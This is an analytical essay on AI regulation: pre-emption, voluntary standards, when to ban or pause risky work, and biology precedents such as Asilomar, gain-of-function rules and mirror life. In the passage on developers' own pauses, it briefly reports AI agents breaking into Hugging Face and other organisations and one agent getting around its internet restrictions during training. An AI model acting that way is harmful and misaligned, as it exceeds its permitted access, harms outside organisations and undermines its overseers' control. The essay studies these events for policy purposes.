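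For someone who wants a standard to bind developers that haven't adopted it, pre-emption is acceptable only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the state rules they replace. The June draft might meet that condition because it has more frequent audits and larger fines. A law that kept the pre-emption but dropped the audits would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The pre-emption should also expire when the federal rules do, as it would under the draft, so that states can act again if Congress lets those rules lapse.

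### Does a voluntary scheme take the pressure off?

A voluntary standard might also make a law less likely. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran survey experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies take part in voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

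The last result suggests that public demand for a law falls less when some companies visibly stay out of a voluntary standard, presumably because people can see that the standard hasn't solved the problem. Promoters should therefore be careful about celebrating a weak agreement that everybody signs. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted in a survey, so they can't show how much a real voluntary scheme would delay a law. People may also worry more about AI catastrophes than about ordinary pollution.

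In experiments reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people became less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers thought the mild measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when people learned how little the measure would achieve and had reason to think the tax would cost less than they had assumed. Publishing a realistic estimate of the risk a standard removes, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, might therefore also protect support for a law.

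So far, voluntary AI frameworks seem to have helped state legislation more than they have hindered it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and California's law requiring such frameworks took effect about 28 months later. The DNA synthesis protocol had not led to a general law after about 17 years. The AI frameworks gave legislators wording to copy and evidence that companies could produce such documents. However, public concern about AI may have done more than the frameworks to speed up legislation.

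Some adopters have also lobbied for laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. A company that already pays for a safeguard has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. This makes adopters useful allies, but legislators should check whether a proposed rule requires anything new of the companies supporting it.

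### Codifying the Accord

The White House Accord is more worrying because all six companies signed it while Congress was considering binding federal rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's results suggest that such an agreement could weaken support for a law. Trump opposed federal AI legislation anyway, so there is no good way to tell how much difference the Accord has made.

The Accord's sentence about codifying its steps allows for a law, but it doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill or set a date for considering one. A stronger version would have committed the signatories to supporting legislation if, for example, the outside audits were not complete within a year.

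Congress would also gain little by copying the four steps into a statute as they stand, because they set no criteria for auditors or tests. The Illinois law is a better model for the auditing step, because it specifies what the auditor may see, what the report must contain and who may read it. Congress would still need to add requirements for the models themselves.

### Legislating now or waiting for a better standard

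The case for binding rules now is that the most dangerous abstainers will never join voluntarily. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block the release of a dangerous model, and in November he called for a power to halt training as well. Such an agency would cover every developer under its jurisdiction, including those that refuse to sign a voluntary standard. It could also require outside testing before release, when the results can still prevent harm, whereas Illinois's annual audits may come after release.

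If an agency could block releases, the law would have to decide whether developers must prove safety or the agency must prove danger. This is hard because evaluators can show that a model is dangerous far more easily than that it is safe. A strict agency might approve almost nothing if developers had to prove safety, but an agency that had to prove danger might block a model only when the danger was already obvious. A workable law would need to specify the tests, how long evaluators get, and what happens when the results are inconclusive. Audits every six months, like those in the June draft, wouldn't settle this, because a model can go from training to release between two of them.

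These difficulties are the best argument for letting companies and evaluators learn which tests work before a legislature makes them compulsory. Hassabis's plan would allow this by starting with voluntary testing. Early rules can also write a poor criterion into law. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations covered only a handful of models in mid-2026, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then, many of the models it covers may be well behind the frontier, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold because it was trained more efficiently.

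The five-developer example illustrates how much accident risk waiting could add. Suppose again that three adopters each have an annual accident risk of 0.5% and two reckless abstainers each have a risk of 8%. A crude law would lower each abstainer's risk to 2%, and a strict one would lower it to 0.5%. The adopters' risk stays at 0.5% throughout.

| What legislators do | Chance of at least one accident in ten years |
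|---|---|
| Pass no law | 84% |
| Pass a crude law now and never improve it | 43% |
| Wait two years, then pass a strict law | 43% |
| Wait four years, then pass a strict law | 58% |
| Pass a crude law now and a strict one after two years | 27% |

The third row, for example, combines two years at the current risk with eight years under the strict law: 1 − 0.834² × 0.975⁸ = 0.43. With these numbers, waiting two years for a strict law is no better than passing a crude one immediately and never improving it. Passing the crude law and then improving it is much better than either. The case for waiting therefore depends mainly on whether an early law would make a better one harder to pass. This comparison also depends on the early law reducing risk at the abstainers, which a law that only required companies to publish documents might not do.

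Legislators can make a law easier to improve by putting general duties in the statute and leaving the detailed tests to an agency. The state laws already provide for some revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's oversight office must include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028. Lawmakers still have to act on these recommendations, so this arrangement is weaker than letting an agency update the tests itself.

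Promoters can prepare a voluntary standard for legislation by separating the duties they expect to last, such as reporting serious incidents, from tests that may need to change every few months. They can then ask legislators to require those duties immediately while evaluators keep working on the tests.

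## Deciding when to restrict the work itself

The laws discussed so far regulate how developers do risky work. A government, a funder or a whole profession can also decide that nobody should do it. Such a restriction can be a permanent ban, a moratorium that lasts until a condition is met, or a pause for a fixed time. The case for a restriction depends on how well the known precautions work and how many groups would ignore the restriction.

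### The case for stopping

A standard can only spread practices that somebody has worked out. If nobody knows how to do the work safely, even full adoption leaves the main risk in place. People who want to stop frontier AI development usually make this argument. They think filters and locked-down servers reduce the risks from today's models, but that nobody has a reliable method for controlling an AI system much more capable than its makers.

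The argument is stronger when a single failure anywhere would harm everyone irreversibly. In RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026), researchers apply it to a hypothetical kind of bacterium that might spread without natural enemies. They think the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear would fail, because the first successful experiment might itself cause the disaster.

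A standard may also make the work look acceptable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks this happened at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes him as saying that employees benefited hugely from the impression that the company's policy was binding, because this gave them "social license" to work there.

Some people object to the work on moral grounds, whether or not rivals would do it anyway. Mowshowitz cites Drake Thomas for the view that a decent person doesn't impose a real risk of extinction on the planet.

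### The replies

Some groups will ignore a restriction, as some decline to adopt a voluntary standard, and those that ignore a restriction are probably worse. A group that defies a ban has to hide, so nobody can inspect its laboratory or teach it better methods. The groups that obey are likely to be the careful ones, just as careful companies are the easiest to sign up to a standard.

Stopping the work also deprives the public of whatever it would have produced, and it prevents some safety research that can't be done without the dangerous thing being studied. Karnofsky argues that a global AI pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the later point that Anthropic's original policy implied. He thinks the world would have lost many chances to do useful alignment research and learn about AI safety, while the earlier pause would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk.

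A partial pause may backfire. If governments limited only the size of training runs, researchers could keep improving their algorithms and chip makers could keep building chips. Developers might then make a sudden jump when the limit ended, with less time to notice problems. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would consider at least one kind of pause a bad thing, though he called this a guess he wasn't confident in.

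Finally, a restriction may be harder to win than a standard. Companies that would accept an audit will fight a ban, and a failed campaign for a ban may have no effect, whereas a rejected draft standard can still influence how people work. The difficulty depends on the field, though. Scientists have sometimes agreed very quickly to stop when only a few of them could do the work.

### Ten groups, a standard and a ban

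Suppose, again purely for illustration, that ten groups do the same dangerous work, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing an accident in a given year. Eight of them would follow a voluntary standard, which would cut their risk to 0.2% each. A ban would stop most of the groups, but any that continued would work in secret, at a risk of 2% each.

| Situation | Chance of no accident | Total annual risk |
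|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 | 9.6% |
| Standard, eight of ten adopt | 0.998⁸ × 0.99² = 0.965 | 3.5% |
| Ban, one group carries on | 0.98 | 2.0% |
| Ban, two groups carry on | 0.98² = 0.960 | 4.0% |
| Ban, three groups carry on | 0.98³ = 0.941 | 5.9% |

The ban is safer than the standard only if at most one group defies it, so an advocate has to be fairly sure how many groups would. If a ban is equally likely to be defied by one group or by three, its average risk is 3.9%, slightly higher than the standard's.

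Whether a ban is safer depends heavily on how dangerous secrecy makes the work. If each group that defied the ban still posed a 1% risk, as before, the ban would be safer with three such groups (3.0% total risk) but not with four (3.9%).

The quality of the known precautions matters even more. Suppose the standard only cuts each adopter's risk from 1% to 0.8%. The total risk with eight adopters is then 8.1%. A ban would bring the total to 7.8% even if four groups carried on in secret at 2% each. Someone who thinks current AI safety practice barely works can therefore reasonably support a ban while expecting some groups to evade it.

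These figures don't include the benefits lost by stopping the work. At best, the ban lowers the annual risk by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the standard, so stopping nine groups is worthwhile only if an accident would do more than about 65 times as much harm as a year of their work does good. A global pandemic would easily exceed that threshold for most research, but a contained laboratory accident probably wouldn't.

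### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They did not know whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread and cause cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

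- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins they don't naturally make;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting early the following year to decide what to do next.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. Containment meant physical barriers, such as safety cabinets, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists kept a few experiments off limits, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It loosened them over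 the following years as researchers found less danger than they had feared.

Laboratories seem to have observed the pause. Only a few could do the experiments, and the people asking for restraint were those best placed to go ahead. Berg had already put off an experiment of his own. The request was narrow, the delay lasted about seven months, and no company yet had a product at stake. The scientists then replaced the pause with graded rules.

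Those rules far outlasted the pause. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them after nearly 50 years with a policy that would cover all biohazards and have less red tape for low-risk research. But Asilomar is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

### Enhanced pathogens

Research that makes pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, has a messier history. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic, but critics feared that the virus would escape by accident or that terrorists would copy the methods. In January 2012 the two teams' leaders and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause lasted a year, after which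 they resumed work in countries where governments had settled their rules.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It lifted this pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing each proposal. Both pauses ended because someone had written a review process, not because anyone had shown that the experiments were safe. The scientists who wanted to do the work had also never accepted that they should give it up.

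The current American policy has no planned end. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and on 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published a lasting replacement for the earlier rules. It works roughly like this:

1. A scientist who applies for federal money states in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research. This means research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. One outcome is making an agent spread more easily, and another is making vaccines against it less effective. Agencies may not fund such work.
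2. If the project could only potentially lead to one of these outcomes, the scientist and a review panel at the institution assess the risks and benefits. They also write a plan to keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
3. A single independent body reviews all such projects for the government, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether to fund them.
4. If the work turns out to be more dangerous than expected and may fall under the ban, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report this can cost a scientist or institution federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

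The reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered. So the ban needs definitions, written plans, reviewers and audits, much as a standard does.

It also covers only federally funded research. Institutions that take federal money must also report dangerous work funded by others. Those that take none are "strongly encouraged" to introduce similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money. In effect, the restriction is a voluntary standard for private laboratories. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all American research of this kind would require a statute. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described further rules for private research as something a working group would explore.

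Microbiologists object to the breadth of the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes their professional society, ASM, as saying the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer facilities and better training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

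The policy allows faster reviews for health emergencies and national security, and it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, which answers part of the objection. But a scientist who is unsure whether the policy covers a project may avoid the whole area, and the lost research would be hard to measure.

This kind of restriction holds because few university laboratories can do such work without government grants. Relying on funding also makes it fragile, since a later administration can restore the money without asking Congress. It is too early to say how well the new ban works. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review panels. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the new system is ready.

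### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a "handedness", like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Immune systems, viruses and most antibiotics depend on the shape of their targets, so they might not work against it.

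In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making a mirror organism, supported by a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had considered making one a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The group thought a mirror organism was at least a decade away and would require major advances and a lot of money.

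Their recommendation was unusually strict. UNIAN's *«Дзеркальні бактерії» можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* reported at the time that they opposed anyone creating mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects but to keep supporting research on mirror molecules. They don't trust any form of containment enough to accept a standard for careful work instead.

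The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. Such an organism would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have also pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The proposed rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build a mirror organism, which makes sense when a mistake could be permanent and waiting does little harm.

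The restriction has held so far, and it has spread from scientists to governments. The new American policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. But nobody can break the rule yet, so it hasn't faced a real test. It has also had several advantages over the restrictions on enhanced pathogens. The scientists spoke up before anyone had built a career or a company on the forbidden work, they didn't restrict the useful part of the field, and a laboratory can tell whether it is trying to build a whole living cell.

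RAND's researchers doubt that this consensus will be enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises their reasons. Someone might disbelieve the warnings, think they could control the organism, or want it as a weapon. The materials are available worldwide, and there would be few reliable warning signs. The researchers therefore want the United States to seek agreement with China and the other scientific powers first, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also advise against secrecy, which would make every country suspect the others.

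### Calls to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the AI Safety Index, published an open letter. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused in response, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

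Berg's letter had succeeded with a similar request, but its signatories were mainly asking themselves to stop. Most people who signed the AI letter had no training to stop, and the companies training models were already competing for a large market. The letter also set no conditions for resuming training after six months. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that pause campaigners seemed to lack "any sort of coherent policy position". He welcomed their campaign but thought policies like his company's were the concrete first step.

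The institute's October 2025 statement has a clearer condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Like the rule on mirror life, this requires those who want to build the technology to make the case for it. But superintelligence is much harder to define. The term means AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, and a developer can't tell in advance which training run would produce it. A workable ban would need a stand-in, such as a limit on computing power or a set of tests.

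Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, of 12 September 2026, called for AI development to slow down, not stop. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked in July for the means to slow down, but nobody has yet set a limit that binds all the companies.

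Meanwhile OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work:

- **OpenAI in August.** After its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, that was meant to prepare the models for deployment. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.
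- **Anthropic in August.** It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests.
- **OpenAI in September.** An agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.
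- **Anthropic in November.** It paused the general release of new advanced models but continued to develop them.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents a leading developer from stopping anything, since none of them depended on a rival doing the same. However, the August and September pauses followed particular failures, and in every case the company decided for itself when to resume. The pauses show that a developer will halt work to repair its safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether one would stop for years because no adequate safeguard exists, which is what the 2025 statement would require.

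A limit on very large training runs might be easier to enforce than most restrictions in biology, since the runs need huge data centres and specialised chips. Such a limit wouldn't stop people from modifying open-weight models they have already downloaded or from finding ways to train strong models with less computing power.

### Did conditional standards draw effort away from limits?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause even if other developers did not. The decision revived a debate among people who work on AI safety about "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards, or a halt, if its models reach a certain capability.

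Habryka argued on LessWrong that the field had made a serious mistake about three years earlier, when it put most of its effort into asking companies and governments for if-then commitments rather than asking governments directly to slow AI down. METR and Apollo, another testing organisation, were to measure when the conditions had been met, while people inside companies and governments worked on the responses. He guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and money moved to plans of this kind. He declared the approach dead and believed that the few organisations that had tried such commitments regretted it.

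He listed measures that would slow development immediately, such as liability for harm caused by AI, moratoriums on new data centres, and taxes on chips. He also mentioned licensing, though he expected it to backfire. Above all, he thought people should have spent the time telling lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction, and he wasn't mainly asking for a sudden pause.

Karnofsky replied that the evidence counted more against the other side. He said political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, but he thought explicit campaigns for a slowdown had achieved nothing. He said the conditional approach had changed what companies do and had influenced both California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. He added that interest in testing models came before if-then commitments, and that most people in AI safety had worked on neither.

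Part of the dispute was about how to count. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said that only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety. Another participant named 14 who had long been active in the field and might have done other useful work. Habryka first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its policy, then lowered his estimate to 15 to 20%.

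Mowshowitz mostly sides with Habryka about the commitments. He reports that Hubinger once saw a substantial chance that Anthropic's policy would force it to pause, and that Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's probability was about zero. Hubinger has since accepted that people should place less weight on such policies, because their value depended on governments turning them into regulation. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer davidad, who thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but no longer considers such an agreement plausible and now thinks racing is better.

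Nobody can show what the same people would have achieved with a different plan, so the 60% figure doesn't establish whether the effort was wasted. The evidence on legislation so far favors Karnofsky, because the laws that passed require frameworks rather than limits, but no if-then commitment is known to have forced a developer to halt, which supports Habryka. Both wrote before the summer's break-ins and before Amodei asked for a government power to halt training, so political support for direct limits may now be stronger than either assumed.

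The two plans also need some of the same tools. A law that stops training above a danger threshold needs tests to locate that threshold, just as the American ban on dangerous pathogen research needs reviewers. Testing is therefore less of a diversion than Habryka suggests. The plans do compete in lobbying, because an advocate who gets one meeting with a legislator has to choose what to ask for. Promoters of a standard can at least avoid telling legislators that the standard makes a limit unnecessary.

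### A checklist

If the answers below are mixed, it often makes sense to restrict only the work that nobody knows how to do safely and write a standard for the rest, as the scientists at Asilomar did. The restriction should have a review date or a test for lifting it. If a failure would be irreversible and several groups would defy a ban, neither a restriction nor a standard is adequate on its own, and the most useful work may be persuading those groups that the danger is real.

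| Question | Favours restriction | Favours a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Do known precautions remove most of the risk? | No, or nobody has tested them | Yes, and most groups can afford them |
| Could people recover from one failure? | No | Yes, and others could learn from it |
| How many groups would defy a ban? | Very few, and they would be little more dangerous than before | Several, or nobody can estimate the number |
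| Can outsiders detect the work? | Yes, because it needs rare materials or large sites | No, because a small team can do it with ordinary equipment |
| What would stopping cost? | Little, because safer work brings most of the benefits | A lot, including research needed for safety |
| Does anyone already depend on the work? | No company or career does yet | Companies, staff and customers do |
| Can a group tell whether its work is covered? | Yes, before it starts | Only afterwards, or only by guessing |
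| Who would enforce a ban? | Funders or governments, including those of the main rivals | Nobody with power over the likely defectors |
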